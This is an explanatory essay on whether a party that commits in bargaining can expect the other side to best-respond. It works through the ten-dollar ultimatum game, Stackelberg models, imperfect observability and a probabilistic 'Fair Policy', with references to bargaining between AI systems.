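# Whether a committed bargainer can expect the other side to best-respond

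## The bargaining game and the terms needed to discuss it

A party to a bargain can commit in advance, for instance to refusing any unfair split, and hope that the other side will then choose its best response to that commitment. The question is whether the first party has good reason to expect this, given that the other side can also commit in advance.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, used house sales and wage disputes to explain how a party gains by limiting its own options, and what goes wrong when both sides do it. The more recent debate concerns advanced AI systems. Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, disputed the common view that such systems could settle their conflicts just by committing to fair demands. That view takes for granted how the other side will respond.

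### Ten dollars and two equilibria

Alice and Bob have $10 to split. Bob demands either $5 or $8 for himself, and Alice accepts or refuses. If she accepts, Bob gets what he demanded and she gets the rest. If she refuses, neither gets anything. They play once, and each cares only about their own payoff.

Alice never gains by refusing a demand of 5, so only two of her rules matter. She can accept every demand, or accept 5 and refuse 8. Each cell lists Alice's dollars first.

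| | Bob demands 5 | Bob demands 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice accepts everything | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| Alice refuses 8 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |

A rule is a best response to the other party's rule if switching to a different one would not get its owner more. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of rules, one for each party, that are best responses to each other. The table contains two equilibria. If Alice accepts everything and Bob demands 8, Alice would fall from 2 to 0 by refusing, and Bob would fall from 8 to 5 by asking for less. If Alice refuses 8 and Bob demands 5, Bob would fall from 5 to 0 by asking for more, and Alice gets 5 under either rule. The other two cells are not equilibria. If Alice accepts everything and Bob demands 5, Bob could get 8 by asking for more. If Alice refuses 8 and Bob demands it, both get 0, and either could get more by giving way.

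So one equilibrium favors Bob and the other is better for Alice. Hers looks more fragile because it depends on her threat to refuse a demand that Bob never makes. Planning to refuse 8 costs her nothing as long as Bob demands 5, but if he demands 8, carrying out the plan costs her 2 dollars. Aleksanyan, Allahverdyan and Bardakhchyan (2023), in *Ultimatum game*, analyze a two-offer game of this kind and note that Alice's equilibrium is not "subgame perfect". That stricter test requires each party's rule to serve its interest at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. If Alice cares only about money and faces a demand of 8, she will take her 2 dollars, and a Bob who knows this will ignore her threat. This argument assumes that Alice can still change her mind after Bob makes his demand.

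*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) gives the usual reason for caring about Nash equilibria. If everyone expected the players to follow rules that were not in equilibrium, at least one player would want to do something else, so the expectation would not hold. This argument gives a firm prediction when a game has only one equilibrium. Alice and Bob's game has two, so the argument does not settle whether Alice gets 5 dollars or 2. Both players could also get 0, since Alice may act on one equilibrium while Bob acts on the other.

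### Policies and commitments

A policy, which most game theorists call a "strategy", is a complete rule for what a party will do in each situation it may face. Alice's policy might be "accept if Bob demands 5, refuse if he demands 8", whereas refusing a demand is an action. She can have a policy before Bob makes any demand. A policy can also involve chance, such as refusing 8 only half of the time. Bob moves first and has nothing to react to within the game, so his policy is just his demand, unless he can learn Alice's policy beforehand. Then he could follow a rule such as "demand 5 if she is going to refuse 8, and otherwise demand 8".

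Commitment means fixing one's policy so that one cannot change it later, whatever the other side does. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it or else forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000, including the forfeit, so he would refuse it. A seller who knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But Schelling notes that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to call off the bet. A commitment helps the person who makes it only if it is hard to undo and the other side knows about it.

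In the ten-dollar game, both parties have a commitment worth making. If Alice commits to refusing a demand for 8 dollars and Bob finds out before he makes his demand, he does best to demand 5, because demanding 8 will get him nothing. If Bob instead commits to demanding 8 and Alice finds out while she is still free to choose, she does best to accept 2, because refusing will get her nothing. The two commitments are the same tactic, since each leaves the other party to choose between a worse share and nothing, although by the standard of an equal split Alice is defending herself and Bob is the aggressor.

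Schelling's house sale has this feature too, since the seller may be the first to declare a binding price, say $19,000. Schelling then has the parties bargain by letter. An offer binds a party once they sign it, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. Before either letter arrives, the buyer may sign at $16,000 and the seller at $19,000. Then there is no sale, although both would have preferred any price in between. The same thing happens to Alice and Bob if she commits to refusing 8 while he commits to demanding it.

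Whether such a commitment was a mistake depends on whether one judges it ex ante, by what the party knew when it chose, or ex post, by how things turned out. Suppose Alice is sure that Bob will demand 8 dollars if she accepts everything, but thinks that a commitment to refuse 8 has a 90 percent chance of bringing him down to 5. Committing is then worth an average of 0.9 × 5 = 4.50 dollars to her, compared with 2 dollars otherwise. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Alice will give in to a commitment to demand 8. Committing is then worth an average of 0.7 × 8 = 5.60 dollars to him, compared with a certain 5. Both commit, and both get nothing. Each would have done better ex post by yielding, although ex ante each chose the option with the higher expected payoff by their own estimates.

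DiGiovanni's 2023 essay uses this distinction to argue against the idea that very intelligent agents would avoid conflict because it leaves everyone worse off. After a conflict there is always some deal that both sides would have preferred, but they had to choose their policies beforehand, while unsure about each other. The essay attributes this uncertainty to private information, as when a party may be bluffing about its chances of winning a fight, and to having to commit without knowing what the other side has committed to. The ten-dollar game has only the second source, since both players know all the payoffs, and it is enough to produce the bad outcome.

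### The ultimatum game, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The ten-dollar game is a small version of the ultimatum game, a standard experiment in economics. In the full version, a proposer offers the responder any part of a sum of money, and the responder either accepts the division or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Experimenters also use the small version. In *Fairness overrides reputation*, Güney and Newell (2013) asked people whether they would accept 2 units of money out of 10 from a proposer who could have offered 5, the same choice Alice faces when Bob demands 8.

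In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants to keep going while the other swerves, and the worst outcome for both is that neither swerves. Myerson analyzes a nearly identical game, in which two players decide at the same time whether to claim an asset worth V. A lone claimant gets the asset, but if both claim it, each loses c in the fight. In one equilibrium, the first player claims and the second defers, and in another the roles are reversed. In a third, each player randomizes, claiming with probability V/(V + c). With Myerson's figures of V = 99 and c = 1, each claims 99 percent of the time and has an expected payoff of zero, because fights and missed opportunities offset the asset's entire value. Myerson interprets the first two equilibria as ownership, a shared understanding of whose the asset is, and the third as a state in which nobody knows who owns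 what.

If Alice and Bob can both commit, their game is close to Chicken. Driving straight means refusing 8 for Alice and demanding 8 for Bob. Unlike in Chicken, Alice gets 5 dollars if Bob swerves, whether or not she does too.

These games are bargaining problems, which *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines as games with several efficient equilibria over which the parties have conflicting preferences. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off. In the ten-dollar game, the outcomes 5, 5 and 2, 8 are both efficient, and Alice and Bob rank them in opposite order.

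The Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known model of failed cooperation, poses a different difficulty. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so neither can rely on the other to cooperate. DiGiovanni calls this a collective action problem. Reliable promises would solve it, but they would not settle the ten-dollar game, where Alice and Bob could believe everything they told each other and still disagree about the 3 dollars that separate the two splits.

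Two parties can each hold out for what they sincerely consider fair and end up with nothing. Stastny and colleagues describe a game in which two players must pick the same activity or get nothing. One activity gives them 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 and 2. A player who wants the largest total will insist on the first, and one who wants the worse-off party to do as well as possible will insist on the second. A coin toss between the two can also be defended on principle, since it maximizes the product of the players' expected payoffs (3 × 1.5 = 4.5, against 4 for either activity alone). Splitting ten dollars between two people in the same position avoids this problem, because 5 and 5 is the obvious fair division.

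### Programs

A program here is a policy written as code that can read the other side's code and respond to it. Programs can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) cites a classic example by the economist Preston McAfee, a program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If one player submits it and the other submits anything else, the program defects, and the other player does no better than if both had defected.

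Bargaining can still fail when each side's program can read the other's code. DiGiovanni and colleagues imagine two people whose AI assistants must agree on a time for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, the people don't meet and both get 0. The available programs include an unconditional one, which always names its owner's favorite slot, and a flexible one, which also asks for that slot but yields if it finds that the other side's program is unconditional. If each person thinks the other is likely enough to submit the flexible program, each does best to submit the unconditional one. The assistants then name different slots and nobody meets, because neither program is written to use its access to the other's code.

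Programs are also why people ask the question about AI systems in particular. A person who vows to refuse 8 dollars can usually relent, and everyone knows it. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, argues that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot, for instance through tools that let others verify what a system will do. Such commitments could be conditional. In one of the essay's examples, a program demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half and fights over any disagreement. The disputes in question range from legal settlements to the division of computing power. Software that uses an opponent's code has improved a good deal. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between programs in which analyzing code proved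 so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best language models scored above 85 percent on a test of strategic reasoning about such code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) contains machine-checked proofs of how every pairing in a library of eight programs plays out, some of them written by an AI agent. A large neural network is much harder to read than any of those eight programs, and DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of perfectly readable code is an idealization. Contracts may offer a way around this difficulty. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies language-model agents that negotiate and carry out their own agreements, so that the commitment lies in the contract and nobody has to read the agent's code.

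## What it means to assume that the counterpart will best-respond

The best-response assumption is that whichever policy *a* Alice commits to, Bob will play his best response to it, written BR(*a*). If the assumption holds, each policy has a definite value to Alice, which is her payoff when she plays *a* and Bob plays BR(*a*), and she can choose the policy with the highest value. In the ten-dollar game, accepting everything is worth 2 dollars to her and refusing 8 is worth 5.

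To assume that Bob will best-respond is to assume that his choice depends on Alice's policy and is the best one for him given that policy. If Bob demands 5 out of habit, he happens to be playing a best response when Alice refuses 8. But he would also have demanded 5 if she accepted everything, so her commitment gains her nothing.

Alice's only reason to commit is that Bob's demand depends on her policy. If Bob is going to demand 5 no matter what, she gets 5 under either policy. If he is going to demand 8 no matter what, she gets 0 by refusing and 2 by accepting. So against a fixed demand, refusing 8 never gets her more than accepting everything, and sometimes gets her less.

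### The leader and the follower

Economists call this the Stackelberg model, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied two firms competing over how much to produce. One firm, the leader, fixes its quantity, and the other, the follower, sees that quantity before choosing its own. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates the leader's advantage with a small game that can be read as a contest between two such firms. In each pair of payoffs, the leader's comes first.

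| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a moderate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a lot | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader produces a moderate amount | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader earns 1 more by producing a moderate amount than by producing a lot. If the firms choose at the same time, the follower expects the leader to produce a moderate amount and does the same, and each earns 1. If the leader can first commit to producing a lot, the follower does best to produce little, and the leader earns 2. Conitzer points out that announcing the plan without a commitment would not work, because the leader would want to abandon it and earn 3, and the follower would expect that.

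The leader can do better still by committing to a random choice. If it produces a lot with probability 0.51 and a moderate amount otherwise, the follower still prefers to produce little (0.51 against 0.49), and the leader earns 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 3 = 2.49 on average. At exactly 0.5 the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 2.5 only if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favor. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that if the follower best-responds, a leader who can commit to random policies does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, except in special cases with ties.

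Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes the same structure in bargaining. A party that binds itself turns an open-ended negotiation into a two-move game and moves first. Schelling distinguishes an ordinary commitment, which fixes what a party will do, from a threat, which fixes how it will react. Alice's refusal is a threat in this sense, because she moves after Bob and has to fix her reaction before he makes his demand. Schelling also warns that committing first is different from being first in a foot race, because the outcome still depends on a second player "over whom the first player has no direct control."

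### What has to be true of Bob

Conitzer's two requirements for the Stackelberg model are that the leader cannot go back on the commitment and that the follower sees it before moving. Alice, as leader, can expect Bob, as follower, to best-respond only if he also believes that her policy binds her, knows the payoffs, cares only about them, and has not already made a binding commitment of his own.

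Timing is partly up to Bob. If he chooses at the same time as Alice or earlier, her policy cannot influence him, just as the leading firm falls back from 2 to 1 when both firms choose at once. *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing* (Van Damme and Hurkens, 1993) models players who can each move in either of two periods. A player can move early, which forces the opponent to best-respond, or move late and best-respond to the opponent. Alice's plan requires Bob to move late, although he has the same reason as she does to move early.

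To best-respond, Bob also has to know Alice's policy. Schelling imagines twenty men held up by a robber with six bullets. They could make him surrender by threatening to rush him together, but the threat fails if he understands only a foreign language. If Bob has not heard of Alice's policy, he has to guess it. If he guesses that she accepts any demand, he demands 8. Her policy commits her to refuse, so both get nothing.

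Seeing Alice's policy does not give Bob a reason to demand less if he thinks she will back down. Let *p* be the probability he assigns to her refusing a demand of 8. Demanding 8 is then worth 8(1 − *p*) to him, while demanding 5 gets him 5 for certain, so he demands 5 only if *p* is above 37.5 percent. Schelling's example is a man who knocks on a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because the threat is then easier to believe.

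Alice may also be able to commit only partly, by ruling out some actions but not others. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) shows that this can leave a leader worse off than if it could not commit at all. In one example, a firm must announce either that it will produce between 1/8 and 1/3 of a unit or that it will stay outside that range. Without this requirement, it would produce 5/11 and earn more than it can inside the range. Yet in one equilibrium it picks the range and produces 1/3, because it expects that if it stayed outside, both firms would settle on an even worse outcome, in which it produces only 1/8.

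Alice also has to know what the outcomes are worth to Bob, or she cannot work out his best response. Suppose that, without her knowing, someone else will pay Bob $6 if she turns him down. If her policy is to refuse a demand for $8, Bob gets $6 by demanding $8 and $5 by demanding $5, so he demands $8 and walks away. That is his best response to her policy, but Alice gets nothing because she chose the policy using the wrong payoffs. Schelling considers this kind of ignorance normal. A kidnapped boy's father learns little about the kidnapper's lowest price by asking himself what he would accept in the kidnapper's place. Even a party that wants to reveal its true position may be unable to prove it, like a prisoner under torture who does not know the secret.

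Even if Bob knows all the payoffs, he may care about something besides the ten dollars. Schelling's house buyer wins only if the seller does not withhold the house out of spite, and if Bob would give up 5 dollars to stop Alice from getting hers, he will demand 8. Reputation can have the same effect. Schelling notes that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen, because it will have later accidents to deal with. If Bob expects to bargain with many people like Alice, he may give up 5 dollars today to be known as someone who never settles for half. One can count spite and reputation as part of Bob's payoffs, but then Alice has to estimate them, and they are harder to observe than money.

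Finally, if Bob has already committed to demanding 8, he can no longer respond to Alice's policy, which determines only whether she gets 2 or 0.

### Best response to a belief and to the actual policy

When Alice assumes that Bob will best-respond, she assumes that he will do what is best for him against her actual policy. People often defend this assumption by saying that Bob is rational, but that only supports the weaker claim that he will do what is best according to his own beliefs.

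Two papers in the same 1984 issue of *Econometrica* made this difference precise. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, Pearce (1984) asked what the players' rationality and information alone imply about a game's outcome. They imply that each player will choose a "rationalizable" policy, which is roughly a best response to some belief that treats the other player as rational and as reasoning in the same way. Pearce showed that two rationalizable policies do not always form a Nash equilibrium. *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (1984) likewise concluded that rationality alone does not require anyone to play a Nash strategy.

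The ten-dollar game shows how this can happen. Bob has not seen Alice's policy, but he believes she accepts everything, so he demands 8. Accepting everything would make sense for her if she expected him to demand 8 regardless. But Alice believes he has seen her policy and will yield to it, so she refuses 8. Both get nothing, even though each did what was best given their own beliefs.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1996) stated the general view behind this in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*. Rational choice is the same in a game as anywhere else, and a player has beliefs about other people's actions, which are "just facts about an uncertain world." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* uses the same passage to explain the outlook of epistemic game theory, which studies what players know and believe. On this view, Alice's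 policy affects Bob's choice only by affecting what he believes about her.

In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni applies this to bargaining between AI systems. Predicting that they will play a Nash equilibrium means assuming that each system's policy is a best response to the other's actual policy. DiGiovanni considers this a very strong condition, because the systems could choose from a huge range of conditional commitments and would be unsure which ones they faced. The essay quotes Pearce's point that a player can deduce the opponent's choice by imagining himself in the opponent's position only if the opponent has just one rational choice. The usual argument for equilibrium relies on this deduction, so it fails when there are several rational choices, because the player may then best-respond to a wrong guess.

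DiGiovanni argues that Bayesian Nash equilibrium, game theorists' standard tool for uncertainty, does not fill this gap. It allows Bob to be unsure of Alice's private information, such as how much she needs the money. But it still assumes that he best-responds to her actual rule for turning that information into action, and he may not know that rule. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, raise a similar worry about the research on Stackelberg games, which generally assumes that the followers will settle on either the best or the worst equilibrium for the leader. They warn that it may not be safe to assume any particular equilibrium, or even that the players will reach one.

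These objections are much weaker if Bob can clearly see Alice's policy and knows it is binding. His belief about the policy is then correct, so the best response to his beliefs is also the best response to her actual policy. Whether he can be expected to best-respond therefore depends heavily on whether he looks and what he can see. DiGiovanni adds that a party may prefer not to learn the other side's policy before fixing its own, and knows of no standard justification for predicting Nash equilibrium that accounts for this incentive.

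### When one side sees the other imperfectly

*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) concludes that a first mover such as Alice loses her whole advantage if the report of her policy is even slightly unreliable. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) sets out the argument in a game with the same payoffs as the two firms' game. The follower receives a signal of the leader's quantity, which is wrong with a small probability ε.

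Suppose both firms are certain that the leader will produce a lot. If the signal reads "moderate", the follower assumes it is an error and still produces little. But then the leader can switch to a moderate amount without changing the follower's output and earn 3 instead of 2, so this is not an equilibrium. Now suppose both are certain that the leader will produce a moderate amount. The follower again ignores the signal and produces a moderate amount, and the leader can do no better than to produce a moderate amount too. This is the only equilibrium in which neither firm randomizes, and each earns 1, the same as if the leader had not moved first.

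Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out random policies. In another equilibrium of the same game, the leader produces a lot with probability 1 − ε. A "moderate" signal is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower randomizes, producing little with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) and a moderate amount otherwise. With these probabilities, the leader gains nothing by switching. If ε is 1 percent, the leader earns about 1.99 on average, almost the full 2. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found more generally that, except for special payoffs, at least one subgame perfect outcome of a game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome when the noise is small.

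It is less clear that players would arrive at this favorable equilibrium. Oechssler and Schlag modeled populations that adjust their behavior by learning, imitation or evolution. Only one process, in which players continuously move toward their best responses, always led to the leader's preferred outcome. For a broad class of processes in finite populations, the leader's advantage disappears in the long run if the population is larger than 1/ε, or 100 players when ε is 1 percent. Huck and Müller (1998) ran a laboratory test, reported in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, in which experienced human players ended up closer to the leader's preferred outcome.

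A small cost of observing the leader's action can undermine commitment as much as noise can. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that if the follower has to pay even a little to observe the action, payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the action were hidden. A follower who is already sure of what it would see has no reason to pay. Commitment regains its value in models where the players are not perfectly rational, and it can also keep its value when they are rational. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) finds that if the second mover in a contest can buy a more or less precise signal, there is a randomized equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

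Noise has a different effect on the ten-dollar game, because Alice's preferred outcome is already an equilibrium when she and Bob choose at the same time. Huck and Müller generalize Bagwell's result by showing that if the follower always has a single best response, noise leaves exactly the equilibria of the simultaneous game, as long as nobody randomizes. The ten-dollar game therefore keeps both of its equilibria. In the one that is worse for Alice, committing gains her nothing, because Bob is certain that she accepts everything, dismisses any report to the contrary, and demands 8.

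But a little noise will defeat Alice's commitment only if Bob had practically ruled it out beforehand. Suppose reports of Alice's policy are 99 percent accurate, and Bob initially gave her only a 1 percent chance of refusing 8. A report that she will refuse raises that to 50 percent, because a true report of refusal and a false one are equally likely. Bob gives way above 37.5 percent, so he demands 5.

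Alice may also have trouble seeing what Bob demands. Wolitzky (2023), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, studies an ultimatum game in which the responder gets only a noisy signal of the demand, as when a government has to judge whether a rival's new installation is civilian or military. The responder has made no commitment. The claimant can demand more than the whole sum, and would do so if the responder always accepted, which would make accepting a mistake. So in any equilibrium with some agreement, the responder must sometimes reject, even though both sides know all the payoffs.

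In every such equilibrium the claimant demands the whole sum, which Wolitzky sets at 1, and the responder is indifferent between accepting and rejecting. In the equilibrium with the most agreement, the responder accepts if the signal is below a cutoff. If F(*x*) is the chance that a demand of *x* produces a signal below the cutoff, the claimant's average payoff is *x*F(*x*), and the cutoff must be one for which this payoff is highest at *x* = 1. Asking for a penny less would make conflict slightly less likely, but that reduction is worth less than a penny. With normally distributed noise, the parties agree 70 percent of the time if the variance is 0.5, and 38 percent if it is 1. These are large errors, since with a variance of 0.5 the signal is typically off by about 70 percent of the sum at stake. As the noise shrinks to zero, so does the risk of rejection. Telling the responder what the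 demand is does not help, because a claimant would send whichever message made acceptance most likely, whatever the actual demand.

Wolitzky's responder can do better if the game repeats and the claimant sees the same signals. The responder can then reject whenever the signal crosses a known line, and if the responder ever fails to do so, both sides may fall into permanent conflict. This can hold the claimant to less than the whole sum. If only the responder sees the signals, Wolitzky finds that a large class of such strategies fails. So Alice's rule against unfair demands may deter Bob only if he can also see what she will take his demand to be, and Bob may not want to see this clearly. Wolitzky also finds that when the parties take turns making offers, each does better if the other sees its offers precisely and it sees the other's offers poorly.

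### How likely a best response has to be

Alice usually cannot tell whether the Bob she faces will best-respond, so she has to work with the probability that he will. Suppose a share *q* of the people she might face best-respond to her policy, and the rest always demand 8. If she refuses every 8, the best-responders demand 5 and she gets nothing from the others, so she earns 5*q* on average. If she accepts everything, everyone demands 8 and she earns 2. Refusing earns her more only if 5*q* is greater than 2, so *q* must be above 40 percent.

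People who always demand 5 don't affect this comparison, because she gets 5 from them under either policy. Knowing that many people are fair-minded in this way therefore does little to help her decide whether to commit. The 40 percent is a share only of those who would demand 8 if they thought she would accept it.

The threshold also depends on how unfair the demand is. If the greedy demand is 9 instead of 8, accepting everything earns her only 1, and refusing earns her more on average once *q* is above 20 percent. If the demand is 6, accepting earns her 4, and *q* has to be above 80 percent. By this calculation, slightly unfair demands are the riskiest to refuse, since by refusing a demand of 6 she could gain 1 dollar or lose 4.

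Bob counts toward *q* only if he meets all six conditions. If each held 85 percent of the time, independently, and Bob demanded 8 whenever any of them failed, *q* would be 0.85⁶, or about 38 percent, and Alice would do better to accept everything. The conditions are probably not independent, since someone who looks up her policy is also more likely to understand it and take it seriously. But even if Bob is neither foolish nor spiteful, he will fall outside *q* if he reasons well from a mistaken belief that she will accept, because he will demand 8 and she will get nothing.

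## A policy that makes a fair demand the best response

If Alice refuses every demand above 5 dollars and Bob holds out for 8, she gives up 2 dollars and he gives up 8. A milder policy wastes less money when Bob misjudges her, and it still leaves him no reason to ask for more than half. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* calls this the Fair Policy, under which a party asks for a fair share and refuses larger demands "in proportion to how unfair they are." The case for relying on a best response is strongest under this policy, because Alice loses less if Bob doesn't give one.

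### How often to accept an unfair demand

Suppose Bob can demand any amount *d* up to 10 dollars, and Alice accepts with probability *p*. His demand is worth *p* × *d* to him on average. A demand of 5, which she always accepts, is worth 5, so an unfair demand leaves him worse off as long as *p* is below 5/*d*. Every policy that meets this condition makes 5 his best response, including the flat rule, which sets *p* at zero for any unfair demand. The Fair Policy keeps *p* as high as the condition allows.

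For any demand *d* above $5, Alice's probability of accepting has to be slightly below 5/*d*. At exactly 5/*d*, every demand from $5 to $10 is worth $5 to Bob, so he has no reason to prefer the fair one. For a demand of $8, the limit is 5/8, or 62.5 percent. If Alice accepts it 61.5 percent of the time, demanding $8 is worth 0.615 × $8 = $4.92 to Bob, 8 cents less than demanding $5.

The table gives the limit for each whole-dollar demand and the average results at that limit.

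| Bob demands | Alice is offered | Alice accepts just under | Bob expects just under | Alice expects | Lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 5/6 (83%) | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 3 | 5/7 (71%) | 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 2 | 5/8 (62.5%) | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 1 | 5/9 (56%) | 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

Alice's chance of refusing is 1 − 5/*d*, which equals (*d* − 5)/*d*, the fraction of Bob's demand that exceeds his fair share. This is the exact meaning of "in proportion". When he demands 8, the excess is 3, so she refuses about 3 times in 8.

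Other graded rules also work, but they waste more. Alice could accept a share *x* with probability *x*. Bob would still do best to offer her half, since his expected share, *x*(1 − *x*), is highest at *x* = 1/2. But she would refuse half of all fair offers and accept an offer of 1 dollar only 10 percent of the time, compared with nearly 56 percent under the Fair Policy.

The rule comes from *planecrash*, an online novel co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. In 2013 Yudkowsky had proposed a series of declining offers for the same purpose. Children in the story learn the rule by dividing a pot of twelve, and the online essay *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates the lesson for ten dollars. In Yudkowsky's account, Alice refuses just often enough that Bob cannot profit by inflating his idea of what is fair. She is not punishing him, since his demand "could be an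 honest mistake". He adds that a larger demand should leave Bob slightly worse off than a smaller one. Lowering the chance of acceptance by one percentage point is enough, because demanding 6 is then worth 4.94 dollars to Bob and demanding 9 is worth 4.91.

### What the rule promises

Under the Fair Policy, Bob's best response is to demand 5, which splits the money evenly. If he demands 8 anyway, the parties still reach a deal 61.5 percent of the time, whereas under the flat rule they never would.

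Only the promise of an even split assumes that Bob best-responds. To do so, he has to know Alice's rule, believe that it binds her, and still be free to choose his demand. The promise of a deal most of the time doesn't depend on Bob's reasons, since Alice applies the same probability even if he committed to 8 long before or never thought about her. DiGiovanni's essay describes one other way to secure the even split. If practically everyone capable of high-stakes bargaining adopted the Fair Policy, Bob would demand 5 without responding to Alice.

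When Bob demands 8, most of the money saved goes to him. He expects 4.92 dollars, almost as much as from a fair split, while Alice expects 0.615 × 2 = 1.23 dollars. That is more than the nothing she would get under the flat rule, but less than the 2 dollars she would get by accepting everything. Compared with a fair split, she bears nearly all of the expected loss from their failures to agree.

Since Bob loses only 8 cents by demanding 8, a small doubt about Alice can lead him to do it. Suppose he thinks she follows the rule with probability *r* and otherwise accepts everything. Demanding 8 is then worth 4.92*r* + 8(1 − *r*) to him, so demanding 5 is better only if *r* is above 97.4 percent. Under the flat rule, *r* only has to be above 37.5 percent. The graded rule therefore does less damage if Bob doesn't believe Alice, but he has to be far more certain of her before he demands 5.

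A reader commenting on *Probabilistic Negotiation* similarly objects that a graded schedule cannot bring a better offer than a fixed threshold would, and that it tempts optimistic opponents to gamble on a high demand. The reader is right that both rules bring the same offer from someone who best-responds. Alice can reduce the temptation by accepting less often. If she accepts a demand of 8 only 40 percent of the time, Bob gives way once he is 62.5 percent sure she will follow her rule. But if he demands 8 regardless, her expected payoff falls from $1.23 to $0.80.

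Alice also has to carry out the randomization. Once Bob has demanded 8, she would rather take 2 dollars for certain than a 61.5 percent chance of it, and if she accepts, he can't tell whether she followed the rule or gave in. *Probabilistic Negotiation* recounts how an employee at a financial company followed such a rule. The employee told a boss how likely they were to stay after each possible performance rating: 100 percent for the highest, 90 percent for an average one, 70 percent for a below-average one and 50 percent if put on a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, so the employee rolled a ten-sided die, got a 6 and stayed.

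The boss did not see the roll, so an employee who rolled the one losing number could have stayed anyway and said nothing. The employee had offered to commit to the result in advance with a hash, a digital fingerprint that would let the boss check afterward that nobody had changed the random seed, but the boss thought this unnecessary. Between strangers with more at stake, a check like this would matter a good deal, because the rule deters Bob only if he expects Alice to refuse when the draw requires it.

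### The same rule in Chicken

The rule applies to any game in which the parties can agree on a fair outcome and compute its value. In one game of Chicken, for example, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets −1. If both swerve, each gets 0. If neither does, each gets −100. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth (5 − 1)/2 = 2 to each on average.

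Suppose Bob refuses the coin toss and commits to going straight. If Alice swerves with probability *s*, his expected payoff is 5*s* − 100(1 − *s*) = 105*s* − 100. She wants this to be less than the 2 he would expect from the coin toss, so *s* must be below 102/105, or about 97.1 percent. At 97 percent, Bob expects 1.85.

Alice's expected payoff is 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × (−100) = −3.97. If she always swerved, she would get −1, so keeping Bob from profiting lowers her expected payoff by 2.97. Never swerving would be far worse, giving her −100 every time. Compared with the coin toss, Bob's commitment lowers his payoff by 0.15 and Alice's by 5.97.

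Whether a 3 percent chance of a crash is acceptable depends on what the crash stands for and how often the situation arises. If Alice faced 23 such drivers in succession, she would be slightly more likely than not to crash at least once. In the ten-dollar game, the worst result of a refusal is that both players get nothing. In a confrontation between armed states, a 3 percent chance of the worst outcome could be a very large risk to take to remove a small profit from the other side.

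Alice also needs accurate information about Bob's payoffs. Suppose a crash would give him −50 instead of −100. If she still swerves 97 percent of the time, his expected payoff from going straight is 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 50 = 3.35, well above the fair value of 2. To deter him, she would have to swerve less than 52/55, or 94.5 percent, of the time, which would nearly double her risk of crashing. If she knew nothing about his payoffs, she could not compute a safe probability. She could still keep Bob from profiting by never swerving, but that is the flat rule, under which they crash every time he goes straight.

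### When the parties disagree about what is fair

The derivation takes 5 dollars as the fair share, but Bob may sincerely believe that he deserves 6, perhaps because he did more of the work that earned the money. If he cares only about his payoff, he will still demand 5, because he expects to get 5 dollars from that demand and only 4.94 from demanding 6.

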